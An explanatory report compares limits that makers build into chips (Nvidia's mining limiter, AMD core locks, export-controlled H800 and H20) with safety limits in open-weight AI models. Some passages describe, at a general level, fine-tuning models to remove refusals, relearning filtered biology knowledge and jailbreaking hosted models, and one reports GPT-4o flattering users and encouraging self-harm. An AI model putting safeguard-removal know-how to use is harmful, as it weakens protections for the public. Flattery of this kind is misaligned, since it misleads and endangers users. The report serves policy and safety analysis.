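# Capability limits that buyers can undo, in chips and in released model weights

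## What is a capability limit, and when has a buyer undone it?

A capability limit is a restriction that a maker deliberately builds into a product so that it performs below what the same design or training could have delivered. Chip makers use such limits to comply with export rules and to divide their markets. AI developers use them to stop models from giving users dangerous help. A buyer who takes possession of the whole product can try to remove the limit.

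Nvidia's H800, a processor for data centres, is one such product. It has the same Hopper architecture as the company's H100, but weaker 64-bit arithmetic and a slower link to neighbouring chips (400 gigabytes per second instead of 900). The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained models on the H800, and its paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) attributes both reductions to regulatory compliance.

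In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) limited language models in a comparable way. They removed documents on dual-use biology (knowledge that can serve both medicine and weapons) from the training text, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest, and published them for anyone to download. These models have much less of that knowledge than a model trained the same way on the full text, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

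### Where a chip's performance comes from

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which run a great many simple calculations side by side. A rough formula gives their peak speed:

peak speed = number of processing blocks × operations per block per clock cycle × clock cycles per second

NVIDIA (2022) attributed the H100's speed advantage over its predecessor, the A100, to four gains. The H100 has 22 percent more processing blocks, each block does twice the work per cycle, a new 8-bit number format doubles that again, and the clock runs about 1.3 times as fast. Multiplied together, these gains make the H100 a little over six times as fast as the A100.

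The formula leaves out the movement of data. A large model is spread over many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results, and a chip can't calculate while it waits for data. A maker can therefore slow the training of large models by reducing the speed of the links between chips, while leaving most of the chips' arithmetic speed unchanged.

Four layers of the product determine how much of this performance the buyer gets. The circuits set the maximum. The full design behind the H100 has 144 processing blocks, but the version for large servers has 132 and the plug-in card has 114. Chipmakers commonly sell chips with some parts switched off because manufacturing is unreliable. Sometimes only 30 percent of chips come out fully working, and a maker can still sell a flawed chip by disabling the bad block. Makers can also switch off working blocks to supply a cheaper product line.

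Chip makers often turn off blocks of circuitry permanently with fuses, tiny elements on the chip that the factory sets once. Firmware, the low-level software stored on the device, controls matters such as clock speed and power. The driver, a program on the host computer, passes work from applications to the chip. Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip, and fuses are meant to be final. A buyer can replace the firmware unless the chip accepts only code that carries the maker's cryptographic signature. The driver runs on the buyer's own computer, so it is usually the most exposed of these four layers.

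### Where a model's abilities come from

A language model is a network of simple calculating nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes. Each weight is a number, and a released model is essentially a file of these numbers with a description of how to arrange them. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change any number in it.

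Training sets the weights. The training software runs a batch of text through the model, compares the model's predictions with the actual text, and works out how the error would change if each weight moved a little. Then it shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. One such update is a step, and in its simplest form it looks like this:

new weights = old weights − η × ∇L

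Here L is the error, ∇L lists how sensitive the error is to each weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the shift. Researchers often measure an attacker's effort in steps, but this measure is rough because one step may process a handful of examples or many thousands, and η varies too. A buyer who has the weights can use the same procedure the developer used to put a limit in.

Developers train models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model trains on a very large and varied body of text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. Post-training then shapes the model through methods that include fine-tuning, which is further training on a relatively small set of examples,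 and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model. A buyer who downloads weights gets the result of the initial training for free and can repeat the fine-tuning at far lower cost.

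Post-training shapes a model's behavior, but it can also add to the abilities the model gained in pretraining. The same report found that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI found its model's hacking ability rose steadily as post-training grew. A developer who wants to keep an ability out of a model therefore has to watch both pretraining and post-training.

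There are four main ways to limit a model through its training:

- Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the data before the model is first trained.
- Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests while it keeps the underlying ability.
- Capability suppression makes a model bad at a task, so that it fails even when it tries to comply.
- Unlearning applies further training to a finished model in order to remove chosen knowledge.

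Suppression and unlearning can look alike from outside, since both produce wrong answers. They differ in the developer's aim, and a developer who tries to remove a capability may only suppress it. There is some reason to expect this, because earlier work quoted by O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, which further fine-tuning can strip away.

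### Absent, disabled or declined

An ability that a limited product does not deliver may never have been in the product, may be present but disabled, or may be present and working but withheld for certain purposes.

| Condition | In a chip | In a model | What it takes to undo the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The maker never built the circuits, or they came out faulty | Data filtering; unlearning, if it truly removes knowledge | Chip: a new chip. Model: teaching it the missing material |
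| Disabled | Fuses or firmware hold down blocks, links or clock speed | Capability suppression; unlearning, if it only hides knowledge | Reactivating what is already there |
| Declined | A driver or firmware recognises a use and slows or blocks it | Refusal training; separate filters on requests and answers | Removing the check or the habit of refusing |

The A100 is an example of absence in hardware, because it has no circuits for the 8-bit arithmetic that Nvidia introduced with the H100. Its owner can write software that imitates the format, but no setting will double the speed as those circuits do. The H800's slow link probably belongs in the second row, because the chip shares an architecture that Nvidia designed for 900 gigabytes per second. The third row includes the driver that Nvidia wrote for a 2021 gaming card. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021)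 announced that this driver detects mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and halves the mining speed.

An ability missing from a model is easier to add than one missing from a chip. No buyer can add circuits to a chip, but a buyer who has the texts left out of a model's training data can train the model on them. Researchers call it relearning when fine-tuning restores filtered or removed knowledge. Data filtering therefore makes the ability harder to obtain but doesn't rule it out. A filtered model may also have some of the unwanted knowledge from the start. Filters miss documents, and Casper and colleagues point to research in which models pieced together general knowledge from scattered hints in their training data. They leave open whether unsafe abilities could emerge this way from data that a filter had approved.

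It is often hard to tell from outside whether a capability is missing or only disabled. Between 2009 and 2012, AMD sold some of its four-core Phenom II processors with one or two cores switched off. Some of those cores were defective and others worked, and a buyer couldn't know which before trying them. It is even harder to tell with models, because nobody can yet list what a model knows by inspecting its weights. A model may get a biology question wrong because the relevant knowledge was filtered out of its training data, or because later training suppressed it. Researchers usually have to infer which from how much retraining it takes to restore the right answers.

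### Undone or worked around

A buyer has undone a limit when the product itself has the withheld ability. A Phenom II owner who switched on a third or fourth core had undone AMD's limit if the core worked. Someone who fine-tunes a model until it no longer refuses has also undone a limit. So has a buyer who teaches a filtered model the missing biology, even though the model never had that knowledge before.

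Restoring the ability that a limit removed takes computing, data and skill. Strictly, one can measure how much only by comparing the result with an unlimited version of the same product. The H800 can be compared with the H100, and O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered twin of their model for this purpose. Most released models have no public twin, so an outsider can see that some ability has come back, but not whether all of it has.

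A buyer works around a limit by reaching the same end without restoring the withheld ability. DeepSeek did this with the H800, training its model while the link between chips stayed at 400 gigabytes per second. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 of these chips in groups of eight. To make up for the slow link, the company gave each group eight network adapters of 400 gigabits per second. These made up only part of the loss, since each adapter carries about 100 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, and each chip had lost 500. Much of the remedy was software. DeepSeek avoided a common way of dividing up training work that depends heavily on the link, and it scheduled transfers to run while the chips were calculating. It is difficult to say how much time or money the company lost to the restriction without the same training run on unrestricted chips.

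Users can also work around a model's limits without changing its weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information missing from their weights when it came with the question, for example from a search tool.

Whether a workaround counts as a failure depends on what the limit was for. DeepSeek's cluster complied with the cap on link speed, but if the cap was meant to keep the buyer from training a strong model, compliance did little to achieve that.

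Working around a limit generally takes extra effort each time, because the user needs more equipment or has to find and supply documents. Undoing a limit in a model takes that effort only once, because the result is a file that can be copied. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Later users need only download one. With chips, a modified driver can spread as easily as a model, but a change to the hardware has to be made again on every chip.

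### Models on a server and models on the buyer's own machine

All of this assumes that the buyer has the product, but many people who use AI models never receive the weights. They send text to a server that belongs to the developer or a partner and get text back. The developer then has controls that don't depend on how it trained the model. It can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, close accounts, and run filters that block dangerous requests or answers. If something goes wrong, it can change the model for everyone at once.

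In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered as a service, then went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could not have reversed that release, because taking the file off its own page would not stop existing copies from working or people from sharing them.

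Baptista (2026) writes in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that once the files are widely distributed, the developer has less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. That is a fair description of users as a whole, since some will use a hosted copy or install a newer version. But the developer has no such ability over a buyer who keeps a private copy and does not want the developer involved. A filter supplied alongside the weights does not change this, because it is a separate program that the buyer can choose not to run.

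Users of a hosted model can sometimes get past its refusals with cleverly worded requests, and researchers have weakened safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some companies sell. But the company sees the requests and the training examples, and it can withdraw the altered model. A considerable advantage of open weights is that researchers can examine a model without asking its maker's permission. The release of DeepSeek's R1, for example, made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time.

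A chip in the buyer's own data centre is much like a downloaded model, except that nobody can copy the chip. A chip rented by the hour from a cloud company is closer to a hosted model, because the company keeps the hardware and can end the contract.

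## Which limits on chips have buyers removed?

The best-documented limit of this kind is one Nvidia put on its gaming cards in 2021 to slow Ethereum mining. The Ethereum network paid newly issued coins to computers that won a guessing contest. Each guess took a calculation called a hash, so a card's hash rate, measured in millions of hashes per second (MH/s), largely determined what its owner could earn. Miners bought so many gaming cards that Nvidia could not keep up with demand.

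### Nvidia's limit on mining

Wuebbling announced the limit on 18 February 2021, a week before the first affected card, the $329 GeForce RTX 3060, went on sale. Nvidia hoped that halving the hash rate in the driver would leave more of the cards for gamers. It launched a separate line of cards for miners, called CMP, that have no display outputs.

Nvidia stood to gain from this split. Smith (2021) notes in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that the mining cards sold for higher prices. And if miners didn't buy gaming cards, they couldn't resell them cheaply when mining collapsed, as they had in 2018. He adds that Ethereum mining is easy to recognise because, unlike games and other computing work, it consists almost entirely of reading memory at random addresses. He never saw the limiter slow an RTX 3060 by mistake.

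Nvidia first said that nobody could hack the software to remove the mining limit. It then said this was because a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented removal, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*.

Nvidia's limit on the RTX 3060's mining speed lasted less than three weeks. In mid-March 2021, owners found that the card could mine at nearly full speed with driver version 470.05, which Nvidia had released for software developers. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) reports a test by the German site HardwareLuxx in which this driver alone raised a card's speed from 21.7 to over 41 MH/s. A more elaborate method, which also changed the card's firmware, reached only 35 MH/s.

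Nvidia took the driver off its site and told reporters that it "inadvertently included code used for internal development", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*. Other sites were already offering copies by then, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reports finding them with a simple web search.

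Observers disagreed about how the limiter had worked. TechPowerUp concluded that the driver alone had enforced the limit, despite Nvidia's statements about a handshake. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, thought the limiter had largely held up, because the driver still checked for other signs of a mining rig, such as a card with no monitor attached. bit-tech likewise noted that in a machine with several cards, only the main one ran at full speed. The handshake may also have been real. If it checked only that a driver came from Nvidia, it would have accepted Nvidia's own 470.05 driver.

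Nvidia couldn't recall the copies of driver 470.05, so it changed the cards. The RTX 3060s that it shipped from mid-May 2021 required driver 466.27 or later. Despite its lower number, 466.27 was newer than 470.05. Nvidia said little about how this worked, but Smith guessed that it had set a fuse in the new chips to make them reject older firmware. The newer firmware would then reject older drivers, and the newer driver would slow mining.

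Later that month Nvidia extended the limit to the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti under the label Lite Hash Rate, or LHR. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that it applied only to newly made cards. Nvidia did not limit its top model, the RTX 3090. At $1,500, that card took longer to pay for itself and was less popular with miners.

The new cards accepted fewer drivers, but Nvidia did not control the mining programs. In August 2021 NBMiner, a popular one, began running LHR cards at about 70 percent of their full mining rate instead of 50. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) dates the news to 15 August. The program worked with Nvidia's latest drivers, according to Liu, in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter*. An RTX 3060 Ti mined at about 60 MH/s before the limit, half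 that under it, and up to 41 MH/s with the updated program. Other miners got around the limit by mining a second currency at the same time, which used the card's full capacity.

The first full unlock came nine months later, in early May 2022, when the mining company NiceHash released software that ran most LHR cards at full speed. The site Benchmark.pl confirmed it on an RTX 3080 Ti. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* gives the result as 117 MH/s, up from between 85 and 88. The lower figures presumably include the earlier partial unlock, since a card held to half speed would reach only about 58. A couple of RTX 3060 owners saw no improvement.

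NiceHash's software did not yet work on the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which had a third version of the limiter. The company released an update that brought both cards to 90 percent on 19 May 2022, judging by the date of TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs*. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* gives the resulting speeds as roughly 30 and 104 MH/s.

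Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, when it adopted a different way of validating transactions. About a month later, Nvidia released driver 522.25 without the limiter. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) observed that the release notes did not mention the removal. PC Gamer confirmed the change by mining Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm, and reported the result in *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022).

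| Date | What changed | Card | Hash rate before | Hash rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Nvidia's developer driver | RTX 3060 | 21.7 MH/s | over 41 MH/s |
| August 2021 | NBMiner's partial unlock | RTX 3060 Ti | about 30 MH/s | up to 41 MH/s |
| Early May 2022 | NiceHash's full unlock | RTX 3080 Ti | 85–88 MH/s | 117 MH/s |
| 19 May 2022 | NiceHash's 90 percent unlock | RTX 3080 12GB | about half the full rate | about 104 MH/s |
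| October 2022 | Nvidia's driver without the limiter | RTX 3080 Ti (Ethereum Classic) | 75 MH/s | over 103 MH/s |

The limiter held miners with LHR cards to half speed for nearly three months and to about 70 percent for nine more, and the full unlock came only four months before Ethereum mining ended. It is much less clear whether gamers got more cards as a result, because miners could still buy the unlimited RTX 3090, and by May 2022 falling cryptocurrency prices were already reducing their demand.

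### Switched-off processor cores

AMD had a similar problem with the Phenom II processors that it sold with one or two of their four cores switched off. In early 2009, a report from Korea described how a motherboard setting meant for overclocking could turn a disabled core back on. According to Tom's Hardware's *Phenom II*, this in effect turned a $135 processor into a $190 one. Nobody could fully explain why it worked. In tests by the motherboard maker ASRock, chips split fairly evenly between those that ran stably with the extra core, those that became unstable, and those that did not unlock at all.

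Tom's Hardware tried to unlock six processors. Two came from ASRock, which had supplied them as sure to work, and both unlocked. Two of the other four also unlocked, but they gained extra cache (fast memory on the chip) rather than a core. An ordinary buyer who wanted a fourth core evidently had poor odds.

Buyers' chances of unlocking working cores improved as AMD's manufacturing did. In *Unlocking the Phenom II X2 555*, Shimpi (2010) unlocked a $99 two-core model and got a working four-core processor. With all four cores on, it encoded video at 21.1 frames per second in the slower of two tests, up from 10.9. He argued that AMD was probably switching off good cores by then, because it had few faulty chips left but still had customers for a cheap model. The Athlon II X2, a cheaper processor, had no extra cores to unlock because AMD built it with only two.

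AMD told Tom's Hardware that it had no plans to stop enthusiasts from unlocking cores, and that the publicity was good for sales. But TechPowerUp's *Phenom II X3 from Week 51 Batch Successfully Unlocks Fourth Core* (2009) reported that AMD had asked motherboard makers for an immediate fix. The motherboard maker Gigabyte confirmed that new firmware containing AMD's latest code would block the unlock. Owners could avoid this by keeping the old firmware. AMD later dropped the overclocking feature from its motherboard chipsets, and according to the forum guide *Asus Core Unlocker and You*, the big motherboard makers then built their own unlocking tools.

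### Firmware from a more expensive card

In December 2010 AMD released two graphics cards, the Radeon HD 6950 and the more expensive HD 6970, which use the same chip, but the cheaper card has some of its processing blocks switched off. W1zzard (2010), in *AMD Radeon HD 6950 to HD 6970 Mod*, explains that AMD could do this by setting fuses in the chip or its mounting, or by switching off further blocks through the card's firmware. AMD normally used fuses for cards on general sale and kept the firmware method for engineering samples and review cards, but this time it sold cards with the firmware lock.

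Owners who installed the HD 6970's firmware got the missing blocks back, and their cards then performed as well as the more expensive model at the same clock speed. By the following March, W1zzard had collected readers' results for 696 cards. Of these, 672 worked properly, 23 unlocked but drew images with errors, and one did not unlock. People who succeed are probably more likely to write in, so the true success rate may have been lower. Even so, AMD had clearly switched off many working blocks.

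Fifteen years later, owners tried the same thing with the Radeon RX 9070, which has 56 processing blocks, while the more expensive RX 9070 XT has 64 (TweakTown, *Radeon RX 9070 non-XT modded with new BIOS*). The XT's firmware raised the card's power limit from 220 to 304 watts, which allowed the chip to run at a higher clock speed, according to HotHardware's *Radeon RX 9070 With XT BIOS Mod Enables Faster Clocks*. But KitGuru's *BIOS-modded AMD Radeon RX 9070 with RX 9070 XT firmware* says that the number of cores did not change, so the other eight blocks stayed off.

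One owner measured a gain of 15 to 20 percent in benchmark programs, and with further tuning the card beat an unmodified XT. Another, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Radeon RX 9070 gains 25% performance in synthetic benchmarks*, gained 8 to 12 percent in games. These owners partly made up for the missing blocks by running the remaining ones faster. This used more power, produced more heat, and risked damaging the card.

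Such cases have become less common. According to HotHardware, enthusiasts routinely swapped firmware until card makers began to encrypt it, which mostly ended the practice.

### A feature that Intel said it had fused off

Intel eventually used two different locks on AVX-512 in its Alder Lake processors, which launched in November 2021. AVX-512 is a set of instructions that process 512 bits of data at a time. Only the larger of Alder Lake's two kinds of core has the circuits for it. A program that used these instructions could crash if it ran on a smaller core, and Intel announced that it would fuse the feature off in all Alder Lake chips.

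Cutress and Frumusanu (2021), in *The Intel 12th Gen Core i9-12900K Review*, tested this claim and found it false. AVX-512 worked on an ASUS motherboard once they turned off the smaller cores. They concluded that Intel had only hidden the switch in the basic firmware it supplies to motherboard makers. ASUS, Gigabyte and ASRock had found it, and MSI soon promised the same option.

Intel sent out new code to block AVX-512 on its Alder Lake chips, but MSI got around it (PC Gamer, *Intel kills Alder Lake AVX-512 support for good*). By early March 2022, Intel had decided to fuse the feature off in production, though it now acknowledges that some early desktop chips did not have the fuse set. Intel turned to a permanent lock only after firmware had failed to keep the feature off, which suggests that its engineers thought the fuse was considerably stronger.

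### Added memory and paid upgrades

A graphics card's memory sits in separate chips on the circuit board, so a maker can limit it by fitting less. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes. Workshops in China refit it with 48, which makes it much more useful for AI, since a large model has to fit in memory to run fast. The Russian technician VIK-on demonstrated the upgrade on video. He moved the graphics processor and its memory to a new board that takes memory chips on both sides, according to HotHardware's *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB*. Tom's Hardware reports that the board kit cost $142 and that the work also required specialist soldering and a leaked, modified version of the card's firmware.

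Intel's On Demand scheme charged owners of some Xeon server processors to activate features already in the chip, including circuits for moving and analysing data. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* traces the idea to the Pentium G6950, an earlier desktop processor with a paid upgrade. On Demand covered the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon but not the Xeon 6 that followed. Intel archived the project's public code on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot.

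TechRadar blames the failure of On Demand on customers who refused to pay for dormant features in their chips. The scheme is therefore a poor test of how well a paid lock resists attack, because if few customers wanted the features enough to pay for them, few would have tried to break the lock.

### Which limits held

Buyers did best against limits that software imposed, and the permanent hardware limits in these cases have no known removal.

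| Where the limit sat | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Mining limit on the first RTX 3060s | One driver lifted it within three weeks |
| Driver backed by firmware | Mining limit on LHR cards | Mining software restored about 70 percent in three months and the full rate on most cards within a year |
| Firmware or startup settings | Phenom II cores, HD 6950 blocks, RX 9070 power limit, AVX-512 on early Alder Lake chips | Owners or motherboard makers removed it, unless the parts behind it were faulty |
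| Fuse | AVX-512 on later Alder Lake chips, and probably the RX 9070's eight missing blocks | No known removal |
| Circuits never built | The two cores that the Athlon II X2 lacks | Nothing to restore |
| Parts left off the board | Extra memory for the RTX 4090 | Specialists add it one card at a time |

There is fairly good evidence that ordinary buyers can't turn fused-off parts back on. W1zzard wrote in 2010 that fuse locks were not reversible "as far as we know", and the later cases are consistent with this. Enthusiasts usually publish their successes, so if there were a simple way to re-enable fused blocks, someone would probably have published it.

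These cases are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker with a laboratory could do. The people in them were mostly trying to save between $50 and a few hundred dollars, which would not pay for serious work on the inside of a chip. A company or government that wanted thousands of faster chips would have far more reason to try, and cases involving consumer hardware don't show whether it would succeed.

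Buyers also have to rely on the maker to say whether a limit is set in hardware or in firmware. Intel said that it had fused off AVX-512, but an independent test showed that it had not. AMD usually used fuses to disable parts of its graphics cards, but it used a weaker firmware lock on the HD 6950. A claim that a part is "physically disabled" is therefore unreliable until someone has tried to switch the part on.

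A fuse protects only what it directly controls. If Smith guessed correctly about the revised RTX 3060, its fuse kept old firmware off the card but did not disable the circuits used for mining. Nvidia could not have disabled them without ruining the card for games, which use the same circuits. The driver still had to recognise mining from the pattern of work, and developers of mining software could change that pattern. Any maker who wants to block one use of a general-purpose chip faces the same difficulty.

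### Who does the work

When the limit is in software, one person can find a way to remove it that everyone else can use. Owners of the first RTX 3060s needed no skill to lift the mining limit, because Nvidia itself had written a driver that removed it, and anyone could copy that driver. NBMiner and NiceHash worked on their unlocks for months, but after they published them, miners only had to install the program.

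Firmware is nearly as easy to copy, but the result depends more on the individual product. Owners of the standard 2-gigabyte HD 6950 could use the same file, but owners of other versions had to alter their own card's firmware. Twenty-three of the owners who reported back ended up with a card that drew images wrongly. Each buyer who revived a Phenom II core had to test it.

Chipmakers found it hard to undo an unlock once it had spread. Nvidia withdrew its driver and AMD had the motherboard firmware changed, but neither could do much about owners who kept the old version. Nvidia and Intel both blocked the unlocks in newly made chips but did not change those already sold.

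Adding memory to a card is different, because each card needs its own board, memory chips and soldering. Technicians can share the modified firmware and reuse their tools and experience, but they have to repeat the physical work for every RTX 4090. The total cost therefore rises with the number of cards, and a maker might expect this to keep the trade small.

The price gap between Nvidia's products still makes the refit worthwhile. TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs* gives a price of about $2,500 in China for a refitted 48-gigabyte RTX 4090D, a variant that Nvidia slowed to comply with US export rules. Nvidia's own 48-gigabyte workstation card cost $7,000. The gap is large enough that factories have begun to supply boards with most of the components already in place, and cloud companies rent out the finished cards for AI work.

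## What do export rules require of a restricted chip, and could the chip enforce it?

US export rules have given chipmakers another reason to hold performance down. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, to ship the most powerful AI chips to China. Chips just below the threshold generally needed no licence, so Nvidia made versions of its best chips that fell below it. The Bureau therefore had to decide whether to judge a chip by its speed when it leaves the factory or by the speed a buyer could make it reach.

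### What "programmable" covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for a chip only if it reached both of two thresholds.

One part concerned arithmetic speed. Chips can process 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, but 8-bit numbers are less precise. The Bureau multiplied a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers, and set the threshold at 4,800. A chip reaches it with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

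The other part covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a total transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from chips other than working memory.

The word "programmable" matters because it makes the rule count speed that a buyer could switch on. If a maker used firmware to hold a 900-gigabyte link at 400, and the buyer could load other firmware to get the full 900, the chip would still count as a 900-gigabyte chip. A maker who wanted to stay below the threshold had to slow the link in a way that programming couldn't reverse. A fuse would presumably qualify, but a firmware lock like the one on AMD's HD 6950 would not.

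The Bureau didn't define "programmable", though, so it is unclear whether the word covers a chip that accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia, which Nvidia can program to run faster but the buyer can't. The phrase may also have been aimed more narrowly at field-programmable logic devices, which the rule covers. Customers arrange the circuits of these chips after buying them, so the chips have no fixed link speed until someone programs them. Read strictly, the standard would be difficult to meet for anything that its owner can reprogram at will, including a model whose weights the owner has.

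The Bureau added that it would assume a chip's transfer rate is the highest value its maker claims in a manual or brochure. An official would probably have started from Nvidia's data sheet.

### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia's A100 only just reached the threshold. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992 (312 × 16), and its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. In late 2022 Nvidia began to offer Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023 with its link limited to the same speed.

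A chip needed a licence only if it reached both parts of the threshold, so Nvidia did not have to slow the arithmetic that AI training relies on. The H800 was slower than the H100 at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation, but kept the H100's full speed at 8 and 16 bits.

Within a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security had decided that its 2022 controls were not much of a restriction. It wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips outside those controls could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek later provided good evidence of this when it trained V3 on H800s.

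### Total processing performance

In October 2023 the Bureau removed the transfer rate from the threshold, along with the phrase "programmable to have". The Bureau said in one reply to public comments that it had kept the transfer rate, but the new threshold doesn't contain it. *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, a summary by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, confirms the removal.

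The new threshold relies on total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and most of an AI model's computation consists of these steps. The industry counts each step as two operations, so the figure on the data sheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. An exporter calculates the TPP for each number format and uses the highest. Gains from sparsity, where the chip skips zeros in the data, don't count.

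Nvidia's data sheet for the server version of the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without it. Nvidia gives a figure of 296 trillion for the H20, the chip it designed for China after the 2023 rule.

H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The H100 is therefore more than three times over the threshold of 4,800, and the H20 is at about half of it.

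Nvidia could not simply have stopped at 4,799, because the Bureau added a second measure, performance density. This is the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a maker could have replaced one large chip with several small ones, each under 4,800, and a customer could have bought more of them. Small chips have a low TPP but also a small area, so their density stays high. For chips meant for data centres, the two measures combine like this:

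| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Exporter may notify the Bureau instead |
| 1,600 or more (below 4,800) | 3.2 to 5.92 | Exporter may notify the Bureau instead |

An exporter who notified the Bureau of a sale to China had to wait up to 25 days while officials decided whether to object. The H20 did not require this notice, and Nvidia evidently designed it to fall just below the thresholds that would have triggered it. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400. If it uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100, as is widely reported, its density is about 2.9, just under 3.2.

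The density formula favours large chips with some of their circuits disabled, which are the chips a buyer would most like to unlock. The formula counts the whole area of the logic silicon, including any parts the maker has switched off, so a large chip with much of its arithmetic disabled has a low density. If Nvidia had instead built a small chip with only the circuits it needed for a TPP of 2,368, at the H100's density of about 19, that chip would have measured about 120 square millimetres and needed a licence.

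Since 2023, the rules have been less clear about whether circuits that a buyer could reactivate count towards a chip's performance. The Bureau defined MacTOPS as a "theoretical peak", and a strict official might include those circuits. But it also told exporters, as it had in 2022, to assume the highest figure in the maker's manual or brochure. Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025, so officials evidently accepted the lower figure.

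### Has anyone restored what Nvidia cut?

The table uses Nvidia's published figures for the large-server versions of each chip, and for the 80-gigabyte model of the A100.

| Chip | TPP | Link (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | What Nvidia cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Nothing |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | Link |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Nothing |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Link and 64-bit arithmetic |
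| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Most arithmetic |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Nothing |

No one has publicly reported restoring the full link speed of an A800 or H800, or the full computing speed of an H20. Nvidia's earlier limit on cryptocurrency mining had a worse record, with owners of gaming cards publishing ways around it. The lack of reports about the restricted chips is harder to interpret, because a Chinese company that unlocked its H20s would have good reason to keep quiet. Nvidia has said little about how it imposed the limits, so outsiders can't be sure which depend on fuses and which on firmware.

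DeepSeek's conduct is probably the most useful evidence. Its engineers programmed the H800 at a very low level, yet they worked around its slow link. They would probably not have gone to that trouble if they had known an easy way to speed up the link.

The H20's main weakness as a restriction was that Nvidia had not limited its memory speed, which is higher than the H100's. When a model generates text, the chip has to keep reading the weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 is therefore good for running a large model, though poor for training one. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence after all, and applied the same requirement to any chip that matched its memory or link speed. In July the government said it would grant licences.

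### Getting the computing some other way

A company that wants more computing power than a restricted chip offers can buy smuggled unrestricted chips instead of trying to unlock the restricted one. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to the news report *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At a rough price of $30,000 each, that would be more than 80,000 chips. These are charges, not convictions, but even a small fraction of those chips would be worth more to a Chinese developer than an uncertain attempt to reactivate circuits in an H20.

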